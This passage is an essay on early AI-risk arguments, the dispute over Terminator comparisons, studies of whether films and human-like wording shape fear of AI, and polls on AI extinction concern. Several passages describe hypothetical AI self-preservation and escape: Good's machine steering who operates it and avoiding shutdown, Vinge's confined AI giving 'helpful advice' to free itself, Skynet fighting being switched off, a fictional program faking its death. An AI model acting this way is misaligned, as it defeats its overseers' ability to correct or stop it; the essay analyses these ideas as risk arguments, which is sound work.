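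Wiener also used stories. In W. W. Jacobs's tale "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son, who has been caught in factory machinery. Wiener expected similar results outside fairy tales whenever people fail to communicate their full purpose to something essentially foreign to them. He wrote that they had better be sure a machine has the purpose they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The tale makes this point memorable, but the point doesn't depend on magic, since the bottle factory example also supports it.

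Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. In a paper often dated to 1965, Good (1966) defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. He expected an "intelligence explosion" because such a machine could design even better ones. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

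Good complained that the point was rarely made outside science fiction and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He then discussed a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one. Good took a question from fiction and worked on it as a mathematician, and Kubrick in turn took advice from him.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, gives other examples of this exchange. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines told by their makers "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" interfere in every part of life and lobotomize people who resist. The story describes Wiener's problem of the badly chosen purpose 13 years before his article. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program that spreads between computers fakes its own death to gain power in secret.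 In other cases, a novelist and a technical writer arrived at similar ideas at the same time. In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and in the same year a writer named Cade argued that such a race would lead countries to surrender national decisions to machines.

Good also answered the objection that people could switch the machine off. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog quotes, he imagined that the machine would recommend well-paid older men as its operators because they were not worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have objectors ridiculed as "Ludditeniks". He concluded that people had to pay attention to a machine's motivation, as they do with politicians.

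*The Terminator* came out 14 years after that passage, so it can't have given Turing, Wiener or Good their ideas. The film gave the public memorable images of dangerous AI, but it added hardly any new reasons to fear it.

Vernor Vinge taught at San Diego State University and also wrote science fiction. In *The Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, so the period he gave has a few years left.

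Vinge thought Good had left out the most disturbing consequence. Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that people could keep one locked up. He asked his audience to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

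Fiction clearly influenced several of these men. But readers can judge Wiener's reasoning about the bottle factory, or Good's about the off switch, without knowing any science fiction. A critic who suspects that a taste for science fiction made Good and Vinge too easy to convince has a sensible reason to read them sceptically, but would still have to say which step in the argument is wrong. LeCun does this when he argues that designers would build in safeguards.

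### Stories as evidence

Some of the people most worried about AI also complain about films. Eliezer Yudkowsky found that when he brought up advanced AI, people's first response more than half the time was a question about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He uses the term *generalizing from fictional evidence* for treating events in a story as if they were observed cases. He first used it in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461.

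Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) grants that viewers don't believe what they see. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date Skynet starts its war. Yet when Yudkowsky asked people to suppose that someone built a very clever AI, they would reply, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in The Terminator?" They seemed to treat the war as if it had happened on another planet and Earth could learn from it.

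During a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in one of Vinge's novels who has advanced technology but doesn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware. Then he realized that he was using details about a fictional character to defend a forecast.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why even a careful novelist's story is a poor forecast. Writers choose events that are enjoyable to follow. He quotes Nick Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, although this may be much more likely than a war in which heroes defeat the robots. Writers also have to settle on specific details, whereas a forecaster can spread her guesses over many outcomes or admit that she doesn't know. Yudkowsky illustrates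 this with a parody in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 per cent.

His most interesting reason, and a sound one, concerns how people decide which possibilities to consider. He measures evidence in *bits*, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Ten bits reduce 1,024 possibilities to one, and twenty bits do the same for about a million. As an illustration, Yudkowsky treats the future in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, as a 100-bit proposition, or one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰. A person would need about 98 bits of evidence to cut the list to four, and only two more to settle on one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to get a possibility onto the shortlist, and someone who begins by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that step.

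This gives people who distrust AI fears a better argument than the genetic fallacy. If a film were the only reason anybody had considered a machine takeover, the idea would deserve no more attention than the countless ideas no one has filmed. Wiener and Good gave some of the missing reasons to consider the general claim that people might lose control of a clever machine, but nobody has given any for the capsules.

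Yudkowsky's principle rules out films as evidence that AI is dangerous. It also rules out their silliness as evidence that AI is safe, although he doesn't say this explicitly in the essay. If Cameron would have invented Skynet whether or not real AI was dangerous, neither the plot nor its absurdities are evidence about real AI. Two months later, in *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, Yudkowsky defended the general point that a claim isn't false just because a fool makes it.

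He complains in the earlier essay that opening a discussion by refuting *The Terminator* distorts everything that follows. Luciano Floridi's *Should we be afraid of AI?*, for example, quotes Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine and then says that such machines might "behave like Terminator" and enslave humanity. Good had written only that the machine might not be docile. A reader who finds enslavement ridiculous may think Floridi has answered Good.

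Banning stories from the discussion would be too strict. The political scientist Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, points out that history contains few examples of world-ending events, especially ones caused by new technology. He notes that the investor Ian Hogarth, in a newspaper essay warning about "God-like AI", referred to both *Jurassic Park* and real research on dangerous viruses. Drezner is surprised that people don't use *The Terminator* more often. A story can illustrate an argument without harm if the argument still works without it, as Wiener's does without the monkey's paw.

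### The quarrel over the comparison

People who warn about AI disagree about whether to use *The Terminator* even as an illustration. In March 2021 the journalist Matthew Yglesias asked his colleague Kelsey Piper on the podcast *The Weeds* whether the danger in the films was real. Piper, who takes the risk from AI seriously, said it didn't look much like *The Terminator*. She thought science fiction had damaged work on the problem, because people picture robots that develop "a deep loathing for humanity" and conclude that the whole subject is ridiculous. She offered the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison.

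Yudkowsky had made a similar point to the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018, saying that nobody sensible on his side of the argument thinks computers will spontaneously start wanting to hurt people. Piper and Yudkowsky worry about a machine that has no malice but is very good at pursuing a goal in which human welfare plays no part. An AI risk summary published in *The Conversation* objects instead that Schwarzenegger's character, though strong, armoured and implacable, lacks extreme intelligence, the one quality that people need to worry about.

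A March 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer skluug defends comparing AI risk to science fiction. It reduces the case for concern to two claims, that people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. Skluug argues that the same two claims make an AI takeover both a plausible film plot and a real worry.

The essay's best evidence is the dialogue. In the first film, Kyle Reese explains that Skynet came to see every human as a danger, including the people it was built to defend. In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and Skynet fights back. In both explanations Skynet attacks because people might stop it, and neither mentions hatred. This is instrumental convergence, the same reasoning behind Russell's coffee robot. skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine compares humanity to a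 plague.

Piper is wrong about Skynet's motive, at least as the films present it, and skluug is right. But the films spend only a few lines on that motive, and most viewers spend far more time watching Schwarzenegger, so Piper may still be right about what people remember.

Yglesias took skluug's side a few weeks later in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He advises people to mention Skynet and make clear that they don't mean the androids. He also likes the films' politics. In the second film Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying the research behind Skynet, but in the third it turns out she only delayed it. Yglesias thinks this is realistic, because armies that fear their rivals will not abandon a useful weapon after one act of sabotage. He thinks somebody has to solve the technical problem of building a powerful AI that is safe.

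One of Yglesias's arguments is weak. He cites a BBC article in which Edward Grefenstette, a researcher at Facebook, says that an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI is "not going to happen". The article's writer compares the effect of *The Terminator* to that of *Jaws* on people's opinion of sharks. Yglesias takes the irritation of such researchers as good evidence that researchers who are worried about AI should embrace the films. At most, it is evidence that the films frighten people, and a film can do that while teaching them very little about its subject, as *Jaws* did with sharks.

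The main rejoinder to skluug and Yglesias is that officials and engineers may assume that someone who opens with Skynet got her worry from the film, which is the accusation Huang makes. They are busy and often decide within a minute whether an idea deserves their attention, and many engineers who build AI already doubt that it could threaten humanity. The comparison may also suggest the wrong remedies, such as banning humanoid robots, or give the impression that people could win a war against a superintelligence if they were brave enough.

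skluug replies that the usual denials are worse. A person who says that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, then describes machines wiping out humanity, will sound confused or evasive. The essay accuses advocates of starting from the wish not to seem crazy and working back to the claim that the film is irrelevant. It also mentions a case in which films helped. The philosopher Toby Ord believes that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two films about objects from space on course to hit Earth, contributed to public support for tracking asteroids, although he is not optimistic about repeating that success with other risks.

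The essay goes too far when it calls rejecting the comparison "fundamentally dishonest". Whether one thing is "like" another depends on which features the speaker has in mind, and Piper could honestly have been thinking of the robots. Her own comparison to a cigarette company also has a drawback, since it conveys human extinction poorly. Different listeners may also need different approaches. A voter who has never thought about the subject might find Skynet a helpful start, while a machine-learning engineer might stop listening. Neither skluug nor Yglesias presents a test of how listeners respond, and Yglesias admits he isn't sure that raising public awareness matters much.

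The wish to avoid comparisons with *The Terminator* can itself mislead, as a disagreement over a Vox article shows. In the article, Dylan Matthews wrote that an AI disaster would not look like the film, and he drew on two scenarios by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In the second, AI systems seek influence until people can no longer control them. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano replied, in a comment that skluug quotes, that he had also meant control of the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

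### Where the film matches the argument

The table compares the first two films with the argument that people could lose control of a superintelligence. Some people who accept the argument would disagree with parts of the table, particularly on speed.

| Feature | In the films | In the technical argument | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Skynet sees people as a threat | Most goals give a system a reason to remove obstacles | Yes |
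| Shutdown | Operators try to pull the plug and Skynet fights back | A system has reason to prevent its own shutdown | Yes |
| Authority | The military removes human decisions from strategic defence | People may hand over powers they can't easily take back | Yes |
| Rivalry | Skynet is a weapon in a world of nuclear powers | Competition makes developers less cautious | Yes |
| Original goal | Defence, with no details of the instructions | Makers specify a goal badly, or training produces a different one | Partly |
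| Speed | 25 days from going online to nuclear war | Estimates range from very fast to gradual | Partly |
| Consciousness | Skynet becomes "self-aware" just before the war | A system needs no consciousness to be dangerous | No |
| Intelligence | The machines rely mostly on force | A superintelligence would outwit people | No |
| The conflict | Humans fight for decades and come close to winning | Humans might lose before they knew there was a conflict | No |
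| Robots | Machines that look like people hunt the survivors | A system could use any means, and need not have a body | No |
| Time travel | Both sides send fighters into the past | None | No |

The matches are mostly in the background to the story and the mismatches are mostly in what the audience sees, so both sides can find support in the same films. skluug adds that some of the mismatches make the film too comforting, since the survivors would have little chance against an enemy far more intelligent than they are.

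The table also helps readers judge what a sceptic has refuted. Curtin's *Apocalypse Delayed* quotes Yisong Yue, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology, who called many of the details of how AI kills people in films "completely ludicrous" and said that if AI did cause a lot of harm, it would not do so in the way films show. Yue may well be right, and Piper and Yudkowsky would agree with him about the robots, but his objection concerns only the lower half of the table.

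The BBC article that irritated Yglesias has the same limitation. It reassured readers that AI was far from being able to control a body. Yglesias points out that Skynet has no body when it launches its missiles, and nobody doubts that a computer can fire a missile. A sceptic who wants to answer Wiener and Good has to show that people would notice a badly chosen goal in time, or that they could still switch the machine off.

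## Whether films and human-like language make people afraid

When Jensen Huang blames science fiction for fear of AI, he implies that people would be less afraid if they had never seen the films. Researchers have tested this by comparing people who watch a lot of science fiction with those who watch little, and by showing people a film and asking their opinions afterwards. Much of this research predates November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and many people talked to an AI system for the first time.

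### What cultivation theory predicts

According to *cultivation theory*, long exposure to recurring media portrayals shapes what people believe about the world. George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, developed it to explain the effects of television, which showed far more violence than most viewers would ever encounter. In 1976 he and Larry Gross reported that heavy viewers were more likely than light viewers to overestimate their chance of being involved in violence. Critics who reanalysed survey data in 1980 found that such differences mostly disappeared when they controlled for several viewer traits at once. In 2021 Erik Hermann, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan combined five decades of studies and found an average correlation of about 0.1 between viewing and beliefs, which means that viewing accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in beliefs.

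Gerbner measured total hours of television because he thought most programmes carried a similar message. Later researchers often measure viewing of a single genre instead. For AI, the genre version of the theory predicts that people who watch the most science fiction will be the most afraid, as long as hostile machines dominate what they watch. Watching *The Terminator* once should have little effect, because the theory says fear builds up over years of viewing.

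### People who watch more science fiction

In March 2020 the research organization NORC surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 1,900 American adults. The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) reports that 67 per cent of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more work on developing AI, compared with 55 per cent of people who didn't watch science fiction. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm. If films turned their audiences against AI, frequent viewers should have been less supportive than people who didn't watch science fiction.

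Those are raw percentages, though, and viewers may differ from non-viewers in other ways. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) analysed the same survey in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, adjusting for people's age, sex, education, income, politics, deference to scientists and other traits. They scored support for AI from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. After these adjustments, science fiction viewing had no clear relationship with support. Neither did total hours of television, the measure Gerbner would have used.

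NORC interviewed 1,205 of the same people that autumn, so the researchers could see whose opinions had changed. Science fiction viewing alone did not predict a change in either direction, but it did in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the predicted score was 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who never watched it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which mostly presented AI favourably, made the menacing films seem implausible. Among the fans, the predicted score was 1.77 for people who regularly talked about new technology and 2.65 for those who never did. Perhaps friends talk more about frightening films than about friendly ones. These combinations explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the autumn scores, so they are a weak basis for any general claim.

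In the March survey, people also answered an open question about what first came to mind when they thought of AI. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, and only 35 of the 1,936 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Another question is whether viewing habits mattered, since 13 per cent mentioned a danger such as a machine takeover, surveillance or job losses. Frequent viewers of science fiction didn't mention these dangers more often than other people, although they should have if science fiction had given people these ideas. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention both dangers and benefits.

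This is the strongest survey evidence against Huang's explanation, but it measures support for AI rather than fear of it. Someone frightened of badly designed AI might want the government to fund more research on it. The interviews also took place more than two years before ChatGPT, when many respondents took AI to mean Siri or a robot.

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, had already found that people who had seen more films about robots had less negative attitudes towards them. The researchers gave 287 people a list of films about robots and an 11-question scale of negative attitudes towards robots. The correlation was 0.28, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in attitudes. Among individual films, only *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, which all have likeable robots, had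 a significant link with attitudes, while *The Terminator* and *2001* did not.

Riek and colleagues recruited 132 of their participants at a London event where people dressed up to watch an unannounced film, *Blade Runner*, and the rest online. They did not adjust for other differences between participants, and they acknowledge that people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology. Sorting the films is also a matter of judgement. Riek and colleagues put Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* among the negative portrayals, whereas Brewer and colleagues count its robots among the positive ones. Cultivation theory makes a clear prediction about AI only if researchers can agree on what the films usually show.

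Two later surveys found similar patterns after ChatGPT appeared. In *Visions of AI in Popular Culture*, a report by students at SWPS University in Warsaw, Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues (2023) began from the belief that popular culture strongly influences how people see technology. Ipsos interviewed 1,008 Poles face to face for the report in May 2023. About 30 per cent said they got information about AI from science fiction films and series, the third most common source after the media and conversations with friends. Of this group, 24 per cent had a negative attitude to AI, compared with 33 per cent of the whole sample, which implies about 37 per cent of the other respondents. More educated people were more likely to name films as a source, so education may explain part of the gap.

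In February 2024 the survey company Qualtrics asked 1,015 American adults about copying a human mind into a computer and making other planets habitable, neither of which is possible yet. People who watched more science fiction supported both more strongly, even after researchers adjusted for age, politics, religion and other traits. Yet science fiction has portrayed mind copying darkly. The television series *Black Mirror*, for example, has shown copied minds as prisoners and as victims of repeated electrocution. People who regularly watch disturbing stories about a technology can evidently still want it.

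### Why the surveys can't show what films do

None of these surveys shows that films make people like AI, because people choose what to watch. Someone who loves gadgets may both watch robot films and favour AI research.

This kind of selection could even hide fear caused by the films. Suppose that, without the films, 72 per cent of frequent viewers in the Delaware survey would have wanted more AI development because they already liked technology. If the films put off 5 in every 100 viewers, the survey would still find 67 per cent in favour, 12 points more than among non-viewers. Judging by the raw figures, the films would seem to have increased support for AI development, even though they had reduced it.

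Brewer and colleagues reduced this problem by interviewing people twice and comparing each person's later opinion with the earlier one. But they could only detect changes between March and autumn 2020. A woman who saw *The Terminator* at 12 and has been uneasy about machines ever since would have been equally uneasy in both interviews, so their method would count her as unaffected.

### Experiments with films, pictures and names

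In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues dealt with selection by randomly assigning 56 German students to watch one of two full-length films from 2012. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who meet a man building a time machine, has no robots. After the film, and again about two weeks later, the students answered questions about robots that care for elderly people.

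Students who had seen *Robot & Frank* had a much clearer idea of what such robots could do, rating it a point higher on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were only 0.16 points more willing to use a robot or have one look after a relative, a difference that chance could easily produce. The experiment had too few students to rule out a real increase of about two-thirds of a point or a decrease of about a third.

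Appel and colleagues emphasize an indirect benefit. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that robots fitted their own values, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. The researchers randomly assigned the films, but not how clear an idea each student had or how each felt about robots, so the later links are correlations like those in the surveys. They also warn that a film about the dangerous results of human arrogance might have had a more negative effect. Their study is evidence that a film can teach people what a technology is, and that the lesson can last for weeks, but a study of *Robot & Frank* is weak evidence about the effects of a film like *The Terminator*.

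In a study published in 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter looked at something closer to the hostile machines of science fiction, autonomous weapons that can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Opponents call them "killer robots", and people who favour the weapons accuse them of using science fiction to scare the public. Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and, as they explain in an article for Good Authority, tested two ways of bringing science fiction to mind. They varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". They also asked people which science fiction films and series they had seen, with half the sample answering this before the questions about the weapons and the other half afterwards.

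Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a great many of the films were more opposed to the weapons, especially when the questions about films came first. When respondents explained their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. Young and Carpenter concluded that concern about the weapons themselves explains public opposition better than films do.

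The link between seeing many films and opposing the weapons has the same weakness as the surveys, because the researchers did not choose who watched what. They did control the order of the questions, so that result is better evidence that reminding devoted fans of films can affect their answers. Still, a reminder can bring out an existing worry without having caused it, and researchers who look at several subgroups will sometimes find an effect in one of them by chance. Opposing autonomous weapons is also different from fearing that AI will escape human control, since a pacifist might oppose them because they work as armies intend.

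Pictures from films may matter more when they accompany a warning. Brewer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which participants read about AI as either a source of progress or a danger, alongside images of helpful robots or of villains such as Skynet. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw the warning with menacing images, and highest among those who saw the hopeful text with friendly ones. An editor who illustrates a story about AI risk with a metal skeleton creates much the same combination as the first. The experiment supports the claim that film imagery can strengthen a warning, which is narrower than Huang's claim.

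### People who have never seen the films

Comparisons between fans and non-fans depend on the assumption that the films have not influenced non-fans. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Envisioning AI futures*. They interviewed 60 students at universities in Budapest, none of whom studied science or engineering. Half were interviewed in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and half in 2024 and 2025. Only 15 said they liked science fiction, yet 50 brought it up unprompted. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from friends or online jokes.

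If nearly everyone knows about Skynet, a survey that compares viewers with non-viewers could miss an effect that both groups share. Fans may even have a more balanced picture, because they have also seen helpful machines such as Data in *Star Trek*, while someone who knows the genre only through memes may know little except that the robots rebel. That would help explain why fans are often friendlier to AI.

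Young and Carpenter's experiment counts against this idea. Calling weapons "killer robots" made no measurable difference, though the phrase is about as close to a meme as a survey question can get. But many people already opposed the weapons, which left less room for the name to have an effect. Reading two words in a questionnaire is also much less exposure than hearing jokes for years.

Vicsek and Pinter studied what people can imagine more than what they fear. They asked the students to describe a very negative and a very positive future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen. The students easily came up with bad futures, often from films. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were mostly vague or modest, such as better healthcare, smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap"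 and attribute it to a shortage of stories about good futures.

According to the argument about the availability heuristic, people judge an event likely because they can picture it easily, so the students should have expected the futures they described so vividly. Most did not. They thought the films exaggerated real problems, and typically put anything so extreme 100 or 200 years away. Only two of the 60 considered science fiction highly realistic, while six called it entirely unrealistic. A few had come to view AI more favourably because they found the films too negative. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film plot.

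The students' opinions of their own influences are less useful. All but eight said science fiction had affected them, and seven of those eight referred to it anyway. People are often poor judges of why they think what they do. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right more than three times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. A student who says *The Terminator* made her wary of AI may be right or may just be giving the most familiar explanation, and a student who denies any influence could also be misjudging the reasons for her views.

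Students interviewed after ChatGPT appeared relied less on films and more on their own experience. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by AI. Some thought ChatGPT made the films look more realistic, while others thought using it showed how exaggerated the films were. Since the two sets of interviews involved different people, they can't show that anyone changed their mind, and 60 students in one city are a small group to generalize from. If the shift is real, though, findings from 2011 or 2020 may overstate the role films play now.

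Some researchers still believe films do a great deal of harm to public opinion. Vicsek and Pinter cite several works published since 2023 in support of a strong negative effect, but at least one of these did not test films. Before people in that experiment used a chatbot, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told them it was caring, manipulative or without motives, and the description changed how trustworthy they found it. This is good evidence that expectations affect people's experience of AI, but not that films create those expectations. Vicsek and Pinter also cite Jenny Kitzinger, who studied how people in Britain thought about biotechnology and found that most did not treat science fiction films as a simple guide to what would happen.

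### Describing AI in human terms

Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador complain that people project human drives onto machines. Ordinary descriptions of AI might encourage this mistake even without films. Journalists and engineers write that a chatbot "thinks" or "decides", and that it "hallucinates" when it presents something false as fact. The linguist Emily Bender has objected to "hallucinates" because it suggests that the system perceives things.

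Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes opinions. They edited published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy, into two versions each, with the same content. In a passage on language models, one version read "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other read "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them". Participants read seven or eight pages of one version and answered questions before and afterwards. The researchers ran the study between January and May 2026 and analysed responses from 815 Americans, after excluding people who did badly on a reading test.

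The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. Participants said how far they agreed with statements about loss of control, including that "humans may no longer be able to turn them off" once AI systems are advanced enough.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with *Bayes factors*, which measure how much better the results fit one hypothesis than another. A factor of 10 in favour of no effect means the results are ten times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it does. Bayes factors suit this question because they can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small, whereas a conventional significance test can only fail to find one.

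With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI could match human teachers. The evidence was weaker for language models alone, which most current warnings concern. It favoured no effect on seven outcomes but was inconclusive on others, including loss of control. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that human-like wording makes people fear a takeover, but it doesn't rule this out for chatbots.

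A separate group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, and they had less confidence in safety testing. This showed that a single reading session can change opinions, and it suggests that a text's claims matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms. The catastrophic headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also raised concern.

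The study found no clear evidence that even these articles changed people's views on loss of control. But this was a poor test, because the researchers asked about different statements before and after the reading. If the later statements were harder to agree with, they could have hidden an increase in worry. This problem affects the main comparison less, because readers of both versions of the articles answered the same questions. The question about AI's effect on society was the same before and after, so the change in those answers is easier to trust.

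Hou and colleagues tested only the immediate effect of a short text, and the participants they recruited through the website Prolific were not representative of all Americans. Most had probably heard people describe AI in human terms for years. Reading a few pages may do little to change the effect of that exposure, whether those pages describe AI neutrally or in human terms.

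## How many people fear AI, and what they fear

The polling company YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans in August 2025 what was most likely to cause human extinction, and let them choose up to three causes from a list. Only 16 per cent chose "robots / artificial intelligence", while 55 per cent chose nuclear war. The next spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 45 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. A journalist could use these polls to report either that one American in six fears extinction by AI or that nearly half do.

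### How the question shapes the answer

Opinion may have shifted in the months between those two surveys, but the questions also measure different things. A respondent who thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are the likeliest causes of extinction has no pick left for AI, however much they worry about it. This may be why only 12 per cent of Democrats picked AI in 2025, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans. More than half of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans.

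The order of the questions may matter too. The set of questions YouGov published in 2025 began with one about extinction. In 2026, the extinction question came last of 30, after people had considered ten possible harms from AI and whether they would trust it to make decisions about deadly force.

Pollsters can get an even higher figure by asking about a threat to humanity instead of its end. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". YouGov's figure of 45 per cent was lower partly because the polls treated undecided people differently. In YouGov's survey 18 per cent said they were not sure, whereas only about 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Among YouGov's respondents with an opinion, the figure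 was 54 per cent. Quinnipiac's softer wording and the alarming news of September probably explain the rest of the gap.

Polls that ask whether extinction is "likely" don't always produce lower numbers than polls that ask about concern, even though people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. In a YouGov poll for Yahoo in October 2025, 53 per cent of 1,770 Americans said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 and found that 27 per cent thought extinction by AI likely.

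The Yahoo figure may be too high because of *agreement bias*, the tendency to say yes to whatever statement a pollster reads out. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* reports that in the same poll, 61 per cent called it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63 per cent called it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. Those figures add up to 124 per cent, so at least 24 per cent of respondents must have called both likely, though it is hard to see how AI could become too intelligent to control without surpassing human intelligence.

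A similar oddity appears when pollsters don't name AI. In March 2026 YouGov found that 41 per cent of respondents were concerned about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, 45 per cent were concerned that AI would. AI is a technology, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. The gap is small enough to be chance, but if it is real, it resembles the conjunction effect that Tversky and Kahneman found.

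The labels on a survey scale can mislead readers as well as respondents. Between September 13 and 15, 2026, the London research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults for Politico about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent called the risk "almost certain", 20 per cent "significant" and 26 per cent moderate, so 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore (2026) covers this result under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but a person can call a risk moderate without being terrified of it, and might mean a chance of 2 per cent or of 30 per cent. In YouGov's spring survey, which did ask about feelings, 54 per cent said advances in AI made them cautious, 47 per cent concerned and 23 per cent scared.

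Most of these polls use *opt-in panels*, made up of people who volunteer to take surveys, usually for small rewards. The pollster weights the answers so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age, education and past votes. Some volunteers click through without reading, or answer as a joke. In 2024 the Pew Research Center reported that 12 per cent of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to hold a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 6 per cent of people under 30 thought a zombie apocalypse was among the most likely causes of human extinction. Careless answers could noticeably inflate a figure like Politico's 17 per cent for "almost certain", but they could not produce Quinnipiac's 73 per cent.

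Pollsters can reduce the problem. The survey behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) used a probability-based panel, which researchers recruit by selecting people at random instead of taking volunteers. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes an online sample of 1,007 likely voters, weighted partly by whether they passed attention checks, which are questions that catch people who aren't reading.

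AIPI, the AI Policy Institute, is also an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for AI. That doesn't make its numbers wrong, but a sponsor chooses the questions and which answers to publicize, and careful sampling doesn't correct for a leading question. Readers should check the exact wording before they rely on a poll from any organization with a stake in the result, including an AI company.

### From 2015 to the spring of 2026

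Because wording matters so much, the best evidence of a trend comes from pollsters who repeat the same question. Such evidence is scarce because most surveys of opinion on AI capture only a single moment, according to Our World in Data.

Monmouth University has one of the longest comparisons over time. In 2015 it asked Americans how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 44 per cent were very or somewhat worried. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, it asked again and the figure was 55 per cent. So a large minority already worried about extinction in 2015, when the best-known AI products were voice assistants such as Siri.

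Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018 and published the results in 2019. They asked about *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant work better than the typical person. About 26 per cent expected good effects, about 22 per cent expected the effects to be bad on balance, and another 12 per cent chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Monmouth's first poll had asked whether people worried about a threat, whereas Zhang and Dafoe asked which outcome people expected, so the 12 per cent figure doesn't mean fear had collapsed since that poll.

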